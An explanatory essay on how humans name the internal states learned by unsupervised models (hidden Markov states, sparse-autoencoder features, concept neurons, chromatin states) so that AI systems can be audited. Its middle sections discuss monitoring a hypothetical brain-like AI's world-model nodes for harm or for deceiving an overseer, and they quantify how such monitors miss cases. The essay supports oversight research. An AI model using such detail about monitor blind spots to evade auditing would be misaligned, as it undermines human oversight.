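# Naming unsupervised learned states so that humans can audit them

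## What a learned state is and what an audit needs from its name

In unsupervised learning, a system learns from data without labels. Nobody tells it which photographs show a dog or which seconds of a recording contain speech. Training adjusts the system until it captures regularities in the data, and the system comes to sort its inputs into internal states. These may be groups of similar inputs, hidden conditions that follow one another in time, nodes in a graph, or units that switch on for some inputs and stay off for the rest. A learned state is an internal state that training created without anyone specifying what it stands for. Engineers can count the states and print their contents, but they see only numbers.

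A name is a short description in ordinary language, such as "expired medicines" or "the start of a quotation", that someone attaches to a state after it has been learned. Many papers call it a label or an explanation. Auditing a system means examining what it represents, plans or does in order to reach a verdict on it. Auditors need names because they learn almost nothing from hearing that state 4,117 took part in a decision until someone works out what that state stands for.

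### Why the data never supply a name

A hidden Markov model shows the difficulty in miniature. Green (2017), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, describes it as a chain of states that an observer sees only indirectly. At each moment the model is in one of K states, the next state depends only on the present one, and each state produces observations with its own probabilities. Take an electricity meter that reports once an hour whether a flat used little, a medium amount or a lot. A three-state model of its readings might look like this (the figures are invented):

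| State | Starts here | Low | Medium | High | Moves to 1 | Moves to 2 | Moves to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

To find the probability of a low reading followed by a high one, add up every route through the states that could have produced the pair. Three routes contribute:

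- state 1, then state 2: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0090
- state 2, then state 2: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0030
- state 2, then state 3: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.0084

The total is 0.0204. Now renumber the states, so that the old 1 becomes 3, the old 2 becomes 1 and the old 3 becomes 2:

| State | Starts here | Low | Medium | High | Moves to 1 | Moves to 2 | Moves to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
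| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The same three routes are now 3 then 1, 1 then 1, and 1 then 2. They contribute the same amounts, so the total is still 0.0204. This holds for a sequence of readings of any length, because the probability is a sum over routes and renumbering only changes the order of the terms. *Clustering risk in Non-parametric Hidden Markov and I.I.D. Models* (2023) gives the general rule that any permutation of the hidden states leaves the distribution of the observations unchanged. More data therefore cannot favour one numbering over another. Three states allow 3! = 6 numberings, ten states allow 3,628,800, and K states allow K!. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) gives the same count for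 mixtures, which are simpler models without dependence in time. The likelihood of a mixture with J components has J! peaks.

Statisticians call this label switching ("label" here means the number). They mostly consider it a nuisance, because an estimation procedure that runs for many rounds can swap two states' numbers partway through. One remedy in *Hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (2024) is to sort the states in every round by a quantity meaningful to the researcher, such as each state's average. In the meter example, state 1 would then always be the one with the lowest average consumption. This is already a rudimentary name, and it came from a person who chose to sort by average consumption.

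Green goes further and denies that the ambiguity is a defect of the model. He calls the component numbers "artificial creatures of the choice of representation". One can estimate from the data the weight of the component with the largest variance, but not the weight of component 3. Even where the groups have a real-world meaning, he adds, nobody should expect the numbers in the fitted model to correspond to it.

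The argument proves only that the numbers carry no meaning, and it leaves open how hard the states are to name. Renumbering preserves everything a person could use to name a state. Under either table, one state mostly gives low readings and tends to last. That state could mean that the residents are asleep or that they are out, and someone would have to look outside the readings, at a diary or a front-door camera, to find out which.

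### Clusters, graph nodes and features

The simplest learned state is a cluster, a set of inputs that the learning procedure groups because they resemble one another. Green retells an early case from 1893, when the zoologist Walter Weldon noticed that a histogram of body proportions in female shore crabs was lopsided and guessed that the population was splitting in two. Karl Pearson then fitted a mixture of two bell curves to the data. The fit yielded five numbers, but the idea of two diverging groups came from Weldon. A fitted component also doesn't have to match a group that a person would recognise. Green constructs a mixture of five bell curves that has three peaks, yet a sample of 1,000 points from it looks like a single cluster. A learned state may therefore be only part of something that people have a single word for.

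A graph node is a state with explicit links to other states. In a clone-structured causal graph, a model of the hippocampus (the brain region that builds maps of places), nodes represent situations and links represent what each action leads to. *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations* (2023) defines the graph by two tables. One gives the probability of reaching node k after taking action i at node j, and the other gives the probability of each observation at each node. Several nodes, called "clones", may produce the same observation, which lets the model distinguish two corridors that look identical.

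Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs*, trained such a graph on random walks through small grids where each cell showed a handwritten digit and many cells shared the same digit. The training data did not include the walker's position. After training, the researchers named each node after the cell that the walker most often occupied while the node was active. They could do this because they had built the grid and knew where the walker was.

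The third kind comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite another network's activity as a few active units from a large dictionary. Each unit in the dictionary is a feature. If x is the list of activity values inside a language model at one word, for example, the common form computes f = max(0, Wx + b), in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from f as closely as it can. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the amount of activity in f. A feature is active when its value is above zero, and many features can be active at once, each to its own degree, whereas a hidden Markov model is in one state at a time. Features can also be renumbered, since shuffling the dictionary doesn't change the rebuilt x.

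Most of the current evidence on naming concerns features, largely for practical reasons. Language models are the systems people most want to inspect, and their inputs are text, which people can read quickly and other language models can read even faster. The dictionaries also contain thousands or millions of features, so researchers had to automate the naming. The results may not carry over to other systems. A feature belongs to a second network trained on top of the first and may reflect properties of that second network, whereas a node in a clone-structured graph is part of what the model itself uses to compute.

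### What the states of a brain-inspired model look like

Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, built a game-playing program on active inference, a theory of perception and action with roots in neuroscience. It learns ten simple arcade games from pixels, within 10,000 steps of play each, and contains no neural network. Its knowledge sits in four collections of numbered states:

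| Collection | Most states allowed | What one state consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Slots | 32 | the position, colour and extent of one object on the screen |
| Object types | 32 | five averages (three for colour, two for width and height) and how they vary together |
| Motion patterns | 500 | a matrix and an offset that turn an object's present values into its next ones |
| Interaction contexts | 5,000 | a typical combination of position, speed, nearest object, action, reward and motion pattern |

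When no existing state explains a new observation well enough, the program creates another. A state's number therefore indicates little more than when the program created it.

Heins and colleagues gloss two motion patterns as "ball in free flight" and "paddle moving left", but the program contains no such phrases. They also describe the model as directly readable in terms of shape, colour and position. This is fair for the individual quantities but not for the states, because the designers fixed in advance only what the quantities mean, such as which number is the amount of red and which is the horizontal position. To see what the interaction contexts of one game had captured, the researchers plotted the contexts across the screen and coloured them by the reward that the program predicted there. A patch of predicted punishment lay along the bottom edge, which someone has to know the game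 to recognise as the place where the player misses the ball.

One of their robustness tests shows how easily an obvious name can be wrong. Halfway through a game, they changed the colour of every object. The program created new object types and relearned how each one moves, although to a human player the objects were the same as before. If someone had named one of the old types "ball", the name would have seemed right for 5,000 steps, even though the type stood for a thing of a certain colour and size.

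All four collections together hold at most 5,564 states, and the games consist of single-coloured shapes. A patient person could go through the lot.

### Ten million nodes

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI that would learn and reason by the brain's principles, expects something less manageable. A correspondent had suggested to him that people could map the world model of such an AI (the part that stores what it knows about how things work), run its plans forward in the model and reject any plan that ended in mass death. Byrnes answered with a concrete example. He imagined the world model as an elaborate relative of a Bayes net, a network whose links represent how strongly one thing implies another, with 10 million unnamed nodes and a billion links. In one link, node 1984357 implies node 9238572 with strength 0.16209. This link represents the fact that cars with a certain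 brand of tyre often have a certain style of hubcap, but nobody knows that. A plan is a list of a few thousand nodes that begins 6405951, 4505739, 3901796, 3394766. Byrnes asked what procedure anyone would use to find out whether this plan kills 200 million people.

The picture is a thought experiment. No such system exists, and a real one might store its knowledge without separate nodes to name. Byrnes's case for taking the problem seriously does not depend on the exact figures, though. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he grants that people could perhaps understand any given entry with enough time. But he argues that some entries may resist description, such as the thousands of unspoken habits of a charismatic salesperson. He adds that careful study of one entry does not scale to millions, that the system keeps learning in the meantime, and that a firm that pauses to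 inspect its system may lose to a competitor. Some people reply that a brain-like world model would at least be easier to read than a language model. Byrnes calls this a red herring because those obstacles would remain either way. He accepts interpretability as one part of a safety plan but objects to resting the whole plan on it.

His picture makes a good test case for naming methods if we add two assumptions. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10 million nodes, or one in 10,000, concern serious harm, such as poisons, sabotage or deceiving an overseer. Suppose also that a plan contains 3,000 nodes. Both numbers serve only to make the arithmetic definite, and nobody has measured the share of nodes that concern serious harm.

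### Precision and recall of a name

Names can be partly right, and an audit needs to know in which way. Say that someone has named node 4505739 "poison" and checks the name against 10,000 inputs, which for a world model may be scenes, texts or the system's own passing thoughts:

| | Node active | Node not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input involves poison | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Input does not involve poison | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
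| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The recall of the name is the share of inputs activating the node that fit the name, which is 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Its precision is the share of inputs fitting the name that activate the node, which is 80 out of 200, or 0.40. So "poison" covers most of the inputs that activate the node, but the node is inactive on most of the inputs that fit the name. A narrower name might do better. If 90 of the inputs involve poison in food or drink, and the node is active on 75 of those, then "poison in food or drink" has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.75.

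Both measures treat the name as a prediction of when the node is active. Papers that treat the node as a detector of the concept swap the two terms. Nikzad and colleagues compute a "clone purity" for each node in their maps, which is the share of the node's active moments that the walker spent in the node's majority cell. This is the recall of the node's name, and it does not measure precision. If two nodes split the visits to one cell equally, both have perfect purity, but the cell's name correctly predicts each node's activity only half the time.

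### Searching, reading and monitoring

How much each measure matters depends on what the auditor wants to do.

Some audits start from a specific worry, such as which of the 10 million nodes have to do with poison. The auditor searches the names, so the search can find only what is in them. Suppose a node named "recipes" is active on ordinary recipes four times in five and on poisoned meals the fifth time. The name has a recall of 0.80, but a search for poison will miss the node. Searching therefore needs high recall, and even a good average is weak reassurance, because the rare inputs that the name leaves out may be exactly the harmful ones. Poor precision does less damage. If a search for "poison" returns a node that responds only to one brand of rat bait, the auditor loses only the time spent checking it.

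An auditor reading a plan works in the other direction, from active nodes to their meanings. Recall again matters most, because it is the chance that a name fits when its node is active. If every name in the running example had a recall of 0.80, and held up as well in plans as in the tests, about 600 of the 3,000 names in a plan would misdescribe what their nodes were doing, and the auditor couldn't tell from the list which ones were wrong. Precision matters when the auditor is reassured by a node's absence. By the figures in the table, node 4505739 stays off for 60% of the inputs that involve poison, so its absence from a plan is weak evidence that the plan doesn't involve poison, unless other nodes cover those inputs.

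Even with perfect names, an auditor would still need to know how the nodes connect. Nodes named "poison", "child", "cupboard" and "lock" could belong to a plan to make a kitchen safe or a plan to make it dangerous. Byrnes draws a related distinction between an AI watching a video of Alice deceiving Bob and an AI that is about to deceive someone. A node named "deception" might correctly be active in both cases.

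The last use is monitoring, in which the auditor picks a state and sets an alarm to go off whenever it becomes active. Precision matters most here because it is the share of real cases that trigger the alarm. A monitor on node 4505739 would miss 120 of the 200 inputs that involve poison. Low recall means false alarms, of which the table has 20 in 10,000 inputs. Byrnes guesses that a person consults their world model about five times a second. An AI that did the same around the clock would have 432,000 thoughts a day, and if those thoughts resembled the test inputs, the monitor would raise about 860 false alarms daily.

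Monitoring has the advantage of needing only a few good names. An auditor who watches thirty nodes can test all thirty names thoroughly, which nobody can do for 10 million. But the auditor first has to find the right thirty among the 1,000 that concern serious harm, and that search depends on the names of all the others.

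## Gathering the evidence for a name

People usually name a state from its strongest examples, the inputs on which it is most active. Weaker examples, near misses (inputs that resemble the strongest examples but leave the state inactive), comparisons with similar states, and experiments that switch the state on or off also provide evidence, but they take more work to collect. Neuroscientists were naming states from this sort of evidence long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model, and they had far fewer inputs to work with.

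### A cell for Jennifer Aniston

When drugs fail to control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brain to find where the seizures begin. Fine wires on the electrodes also pick up the firing of individual neurons. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded neurons in the hippocampus and nearby regions of eight such patients. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. Whenever a picture activated a neuron, the researchers showed the patient three to eight other pictures of the same person or thing, usually within hours.

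One neuron responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, and to none of the other 80 pictures in its session. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, her written name, and pictures of her in costume as Catwoman. A photograph and a written name share no colours or shapes, so the neuron was not detecting a simple visual pattern. The team recorded 993 units, some of which were several neurons whose signals could not be separated in the wire recordings. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different views of the same subject.

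One unit recorded in a patient responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient thought both buildings were the opera house. Without that information, the unit would look like a mixed state. An audit should record the patient's belief, because the aim is to find out how the system interprets its inputs.

Despite these results, Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each neuron stands for one thing. Some units responded to two people, and the sessions covered only a tiny part of what a person can recognise. They also noted that half an hour with a patient was enough to find a picture that made a neuron respond, which should almost never happen if each neuron responded to only one thing.

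### What one response in a hundred implies

That last argument can be put in numbers. Suppose that the patient recognises 20,000 different things and sees pictures of 100 of them. If a neuron responds to only one thing, the chance that this thing is among the pictures is 100 in 20,000, or 0.5%. Now suppose that the neuron responds to 100 of the 20,000 things. Each picture then has a 0.5% chance of activating it, and the chance that exactly one of the 100 pictures does so is

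100 × 0.005 × 0.995⁹⁹ ≈ 0.30, or 30%.

A neuron that responds to 100 things is about 60 times as likely to produce a single response as a neuron that responds to only one. Someone who thought the two kinds were equally common before the experiment should now put the chance that the neuron responds to only one thing at about 1 in 60.

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) did the full version of this calculation in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. They wrote *a* for the share of things to which a neuron responds and began by treating every value of *a* as equally likely. After a neuron responds to *s* of *S* pictures, the probability of each value is proportional to *a*ˢ(1 − *a*)ˢ′, where *s*′ = *S* − *s*. For one response to 100 pictures, the most likely value is 1%. This is too high for a typical neuron because it leaves out the neurons on the same wires that responded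 to nothing. Including those, using 1,425 units from 34 sessions, lowered the average estimate to 0.54%. They assumed that an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, so each neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of them. They considered this an upper bound, partly because the electrodes miss neurons that stay silent and partly because the pictures showed familiar subjects, which may activate more neurons than unfamiliar ones.

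The estimate assumes that all neurons have the same *a*, but a result in the paper is evidence against this. With *a* at 0.54%, about 15.9 units should have responded in a typical session, but the average was 7.9. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, found that the assumption fitted newer data extremely poorly. A model with two groups of neurons fitted much better. In the hippocampus, 7% of the neurons responded to 2.6% of the pictures and the other 93% to only 0.1%. By these figures, about 85% of the neurons that respond to exactly one picture out of 97 belong to the larger group. Since 0.1% of 20,000 is 20, a neuron like the one for Jennifer Aniston more plausibly responds to a couple of dozen things than to a hundred. Magyar and Collins suspect that 20,000 is much too low, because people also remember events, and a larger total would raise the number of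 things each neuron responds to.

The other things a neuron responds to are often related to the first. The Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (De Falco, Ison and colleagues, 2016) compared neurons' responses with patients' ratings of how closely people and places were associated, and found that a neuron that responded to several subjects typically responded to related ones. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron that responded to the smell, picture and written name of liquorice, and also to the smell of anise, an ingredient of liquorice sweets. So the name "Jennifer Aniston" may be too narrow but still roughly right.

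Neuroscientists also disagree about what links the things that a single neuron responds to. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, which draws on 3,173 neurons, proposes that each one responds to a region of visual feature space, or roughly, to objects that look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, favour learned associations. They object that one study of this kind showed each picture only once and accepted weak responses, and that the responses came too late to belong to visual perception. More pictures would help settle the question only if they showed more kinds of thing. The recordings in *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* used 500 pictures per task, but these came from 50 categories in one task and 10 in the other.

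### The same neuron in three datasets

A language model can process millions of inputs overnight, and a single pass over a dataset yields the strongest examples of every state. But this doesn't solve the problem of the missing pictures if all the inputs come from one source, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took 624,712 sentences from four datasets and fed them to BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. For a given neuron, they then read the ten sentences from each dataset that activated it most.

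In 164,246 questions from Quora, neuron 221 was most active on questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its strongest examples were historical events in sentences that began with a date. In novels, they were sentences such as one where a character takes a walkie-talkie out of his coat. Each set of examples alone would have supported a confident name. Across the four datasets, the neurons the team examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

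The most damaging result came from a control in which the researchers also picked random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 neurons. There is no particular reason to expect such a direction to stand for anything. Two people then looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets from neurons and 82% of the sets from random directions, but in only 14% of sets drawn at random from the data. A clear pattern among the strongest examples is thus poor evidence that a state stands for something, because an arbitrary direction gives one just as often.

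Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the effect to three causes. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, so the furthest sentences differ from one dataset to the next. Finally, people see patterns too readily. One annotator found a pattern in 56% of the sets, and another found an average of 1.6 patterns per set.

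Researchers have since largely moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, but the evidence for a name still depends on the dataset. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) took 1,850 features of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, that a public library listed as "dead" because no text in its sample had activated them. They wrote new inputs based on the words that each feature makes the model more or less likely to produce. These inputs activated 62% of the features trained on the model's main stream of activity and 9.1% of those trained on the output of its feed-forward (MLP) layers. In most successful cases, though, the input was a single word or word fragment after the marker that opens a text. Such an input proves that the feature can activate, but it is little evidence that the feature matters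 in ordinary use.

### Weaker examples and near misses

Once a state's activity has been recorded, sampling the rest of its range takes little except reading time. This sampling matters because the strongest examples usually look cleaner than the others. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports a neuron that responded very selectively to a picture of Stonehenge. That picture accounted for 45% of the neuron's spikes, and the rest came during 11 other pictures or between trials. The name "Stonehenge" therefore has a recall of only 0.45 if one counts spikes instead of strong responses.

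The BERT study includes an easy way to use a neuron's whole range of activity. For each neuron, the team sorted sentences into fifths by activity and counted how often each of 915 common words occurred in each fifth. By chance, a word's frequency would rise or fall steadily across all five in 1.7% of cases. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce across four datasets. Some neurons therefore keep part of their meaning from one dataset to another, which can easily be missed in a list of the top ten sentences.

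A near miss can rule out a candidate name. The Halle Berry neuron did not respond to Catwoman when someone else wore the costume, which rules out "Catwoman". Arruda and Quian Quiroga show a neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. This rules out "actors in the *Rocky* films", a name that the two positive responses alone would suggest.

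Near misses take more work to collect than stored examples because someone has to think of them, which requires already suspecting what the name might be. They also have to be close to the suspected concept. *Single-neuron mechanisms of neural adaptation in the human temporal lobe* argues that earlier studies made neurons look all-or-none because their pictures had so little in common. With many pictures from narrow groups such as insects or clothes, neurons responded to several members of a group to different degrees. A lack of response to a mixed set of pictures is even weaker evidence when the neuron responded to none of them, because, as *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* points out, the neuron might have proved selective if the researchers had shown the right concept.

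### Neighbouring states

A name should also distinguish a state from the states most like it. If two nodes are both active on poisoned food, the examples they share don't show how they differ, so the auditor needs inputs that activate one but not the other. Finding these inputs is quick because the activity is already stored. Reading them takes longer, especially if the similar states have no names either.

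The auditor has to choose what counts as a neighbour. Physical position doesn't help in the human hippocampus, where adjacent neurons typically respond to unrelated things. The auditor can find neighbouring features by comparing their directions, and neighbouring graph nodes by following their links. In the clone-structured graphs described earlier, the links may be the only evidence that separates two nodes, since pictures of two identical-looking corridors would not show which node stands for which corridor.

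### What a state does

All the evidence so far concerns what activates a state, but an auditor may care more about what the state then causes. The recordings by Quian Quiroga and colleagues don't show this, because the team observed the neurons without activating them. In a language model, a researcher can set a feature to a high value by hand, which is called steering, and watch how the text changes.

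A name can fit the inputs that activate a feature without describing the feature's effect on the output, and vice versa. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score, for how well its associated words match the inputs that activate it, and an output score, for how much it pushes the model towards those words. One feature is strongly active on the word "primary" and scores 0.82 for input but close to zero for output. At a high setting it makes the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Another feature scores zero for input and 0.81 for output, and steers the model into fluent text about hair, an effect that its strongest activating examples would not have revealed.

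Gur-Arieh and colleagues use two methods to describe a feature by its effect on the model's output. The first, vocabulary projection, runs no text through the model. A feature adds a fixed list of numbers, v, to the model's activity, and the model has a matrix W that turns its final activity into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Multiplying W by a rescaled v gives the words that the feature directly promotes or suppresses, and the top and bottom 50 go to a naming model. This ignores how later layers process the feature. The second method, token change, includes those layers by steering the model. It runs 32 short texts with and without the feature held at a high value, and collects the words whose scores change most.

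To compare the resulting names, the team gave each name two tests. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the name passed if the first five produced the higher average activity. For the output test, a judge model read three sets of texts, one written while the feature was switched on and two written under other features, and had to pick the set that fitted the name. Guessing succeeds a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of names that passed, for features from the feed-forward layers of two models:

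| Evidence behind the name | Llama-3.1 8B, input | Llama-3.1 8B, output | GPT-2 small, input | GPT-2 small, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 56.4 | 49.6 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 | 48.2 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| Token change | 25.4 | 53.1 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| All three, pooled before naming | 62.7 | 51.6 | 50.2 | 37.1 |
| All three, named separately and joined | 39.1 | 55.5 | 24.4 | 37.2 |

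For GPT-2, names based on the strongest examples did no better than guessing on the output test. The gains from output evidence are modest, and most are within a few points of the margin of error. More surprisingly, output evidence alone is weak at predicting what activates a feature, yet adding it to the strongest examples raised the pass rate on the input test by 6 points in one model and 10 in the other.

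The researchers also compared the input and output names by hand for 100 Gemma features whose names had passed both tests. The two names were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output name was a broader version of the input name. For another 23, the names covered different aspects that made sense together, and for 13 they had no clear relation. One feature is active on sentences about business and competition, and pushes the model towards "war". Only the two facts together suggest trade wars and bidding wars.

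Output evidence also takes little computation to gather. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that finding the strongest examples in a small sample of text for all the feed-forward neurons of Gemma-2 2B takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. Projection needs about 140 times fewer operations, and token change about 390 times fewer.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that steering with one feature also activates features with similar directions, which may cause part of the effect. The experiment is still necessary, because statistics can't reliably predict the effect of steering. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that, for the features with the strongest statistical link to an outcome, the link was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering and had the opposite sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the group.

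Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that some interventions create an "interpretability illusion" because they change a model's output through a route the model does not normally use. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered that this definition would also count good explanations as illusions, and they attributed the practical examples to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its method. Switching off a state on inputs where it is normally active is a useful check because it tests a role the state actually plays. But if nothing changes, other states may be carrying the same information.

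Projection would not work on a brain-like world model whose nodes have no fixed mapping to a vocabulary. Engineers could still switch a node on and record which plans change, if they can access individual nodes and rerun the system from the same starting point.

### A minimum record for one state

The record below shows the minimum evidence someone should have before naming a state. It uses node 4505739, the invented node from the previous section, which was active on 100 of 10,000 inputs. The record's details are also invented.

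| Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|
| State and version | Node 4505739, in a copy of the system saved on 3 March |
| Inputs searched | 6,000 household scenes, 3,000 texts and 1,000 of the system's own passing thoughts |
| Strongest examples, by source | Scenes: rat bait spilled into flour. Texts: arsenic in a character's tea. Thoughts: whether a mushroom in the soup is safe |
| Whole range | From the strongest fifth of the 100 active inputs to the weakest, 20, 19, 17, 12 and 7 out of 20 involve poison in food or drink. Of the 20 inputs with no poison at all, 14 involve spoiled food |
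| Near misses | Inactive on a closed bottle of bleach, a snake bite and a song called "Poison". Also inactive on 15 inputs with poisoned food or drink, in 11 of which only an animal might eat it |
| Nearest neighbour | Node 7720418, active on 61 of the same inputs but also on mould on walls |
| Switched on | In 50 ordinary kitchen scenes, the system planned to throw the food away in 31, against 2 when a random node was switched on |
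| Switched off | In 20 scenes with poisoned food, the system planned to serve it in 9, against 1 when a random node was switched off |
| Not covered | Any input in which the system itself considers poisoning someone |

The strongest examples alone would suggest the name "poison in food or drink". The spoiled food, the animals and the discarded meals instead suggest something like "food that a person should not eat", and a node that helps keep people safe. But the record doesn't show what the node would do in the last entry, which is the case an auditor would most want to know about.

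## Naming states by hand

Researchers in genomics, animal behaviour and text analysis regularly use evidence of this kind to name states. Their models have about ten to a few hundred states, so people can look at every one. Their papers describe how they chose the names and sometimes how accurate the names proved, although none of these researchers set out to audit anything.

### Chromatin states

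A cell's DNA winds around proteins called histones. The cell attaches small chemical groups to the histones, and these marks vary with how it is using the DNA there. For example, the mark H3K36me3 tends to lie along genes in use, and H3K27me3 along genes that the cell keeps switched off. The program ChromHMM fits a hidden Markov model to such marks. It divides the genome into intervals of 200 DNA letters, records which marks each interval carries, and learns a preset number of states, each with its own probability of showing each mark. It outputs the states as numbered rows in a table.

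Mazzetto, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of the distribution and dynamics of chromatin states*, applied ChromHMM to the germ cells of the worm *C. elegans*, which develop into sperm or eggs. They gave it five marks and a measure of how open the DNA is, tried several numbers of states and chose 12. They named the states using the table of marks, the share of each state that falls in each known part of a gene, and the distribution of each state around the points where transcription (the copying of a gene into RNA) starts and ends. "TSS" in the names stands for transcription start site. Heterochromatin is tightly packed DNA, euchromatin is loosely packed DNA, and Polycomb proteins add H3K27me3.

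| State | What the outputs show | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High H3K9me3 | Heterochromatin 1 |
| 2 | High H3K9me3 and H3K27me3 | Heterochromatin 2 |
| 3 | High H3K27me3 alone | Polycomb repressed |
| 4 | Little of any mark | Quiescent |
| 5 | Open DNA, high H3K27me3 around the start site | Strongly inactive TSS |
| 6 | Open DNA, low H3K27me3 around the start site | Weakly inactive TSS |
| 7 | Open DNA, active and repressive marks around the start site | Primed TSS |
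| 8 | High H3K27ac near the start site | Active TSS |
| 9 | High H3K27ac at the start site, H3K4me3 and H3K36me3 along the gene | Active TSS–gene body |
| 10 | H3K4me3 and H3K36me3 along the gene, without high H3K27ac | Active transcription |
| 11 | H3K4me3 and H3K36me3, DNA not very open | Euchromatin 1 |
| 12 | H3K4me3 and H3K36me3, DNA very open | Euchromatin 2 |

The name "quiescent" adds little to what its row shows, but "active transcription" implies that the cell is copying these genes, which none of the model's inputs measured. The team therefore checked RNA levels and found that genes in states 7 to 12 had more RNA overall than genes in states 1 to 6. They also checked genes for making sperm, which should be off in adult worms that have switched to making eggs, and found 82% of them in states 1 to 6. These checks are good evidence for the names because they use data that the model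 never received.

Among the genes that germ cells use before they become sperm or eggs, 28 were exceptions. They were in "heterochromatin 1", which is supposed to be silent, but their RNA was particularly abundant. The RNA may have been left over from an earlier stage, or the cell may really copy some genes in tightly packed DNA. If the cell does copy them, the name fits the state in general but is misleading for these 28 genes.

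A name can also imply a theory about what a state does. Mazzetto and colleagues suggest that state 5 may serve the same function as the "poised" state in other animals, which keeps a gene off but ready for rapid use in the embryo. In mammals, however, poised genes are marked by both H3K27me3 and H3K4me3, and no state in the worm's germ cells has that combination. The names "poised" and "strongly inactive" are both compatible with the same row of the table, but only "poised" leads a reader to expect that the gene will switch on soon.

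Researchers sometimes reduce the number of states after the program has learned them. Lucini, Petrini and colleagues (2024), in *Biochemical properties of chromatin domains define genome compartmentalization*, learned 15 states each for human and mouse cells and chose names to match an established list as closely as possible. They then merged states with nearly identical marks, leaving 14 for the human cells and 13 for the mouse cells. *Dynamic histone modification signatures coordinate developmental programs in strawberry fruit ripening* reports a reduction from 17 states to eight, based on biological relevance. In *Widespread reorganisation of pluripotent factor binding and gene regulatory interactions*, a study of human stem cells, the researchers reduced 16 states to seven and called one of them "unclassified" because it combined marks that normally have opposite meanings. Such a name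 is useful in an audit because readers can see that they shouldn't rely on it.

### Syllables of mouse behaviour

Motion Sequencing (MoSeq) divides recordings of a moving animal into short, recurring pieces called syllables. A syllable may be a turn, a pause or a rear (standing up on the hind legs), and usually lasts less than a second. The newer version, keypoint-MoSeq, works from the positions of body points that other software has tracked in ordinary video.

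Ritter, Shipley and colleagues (2025), in *Social context restructures behavioral syntax in mice*, filmed 20 mice alone and in pairs to find out how company changes what they do. Their procedure for naming was simple:

1. They kept the 32 syllables that each made up more than 0.5% of all occurrences.
2. For each one, they used the program's own tools to compile 24 example clips.
3. They watched the clips and named the syllable after what most of them showed.
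4. They did this before any further analysis, so that the results could not influence the names.

They also published how many of the clips fitted each name, which few naming studies do. Some of their entries:

| Syllable | Name | Clips that fit | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | sniffing | 23 of 24 | 20 of the 23 at corners and edges of the box |
| 1 | turn_left | 17 of 24 | 8 of the 17 involve coming down from a rear |
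| 27 | turn_right_stationary3 | 20 of 24 | in various contexts |
| 4 | unclear_contraction | 8 of 24 | some rightward bias |
| 24 | unclear | none given | no clear behaviour |

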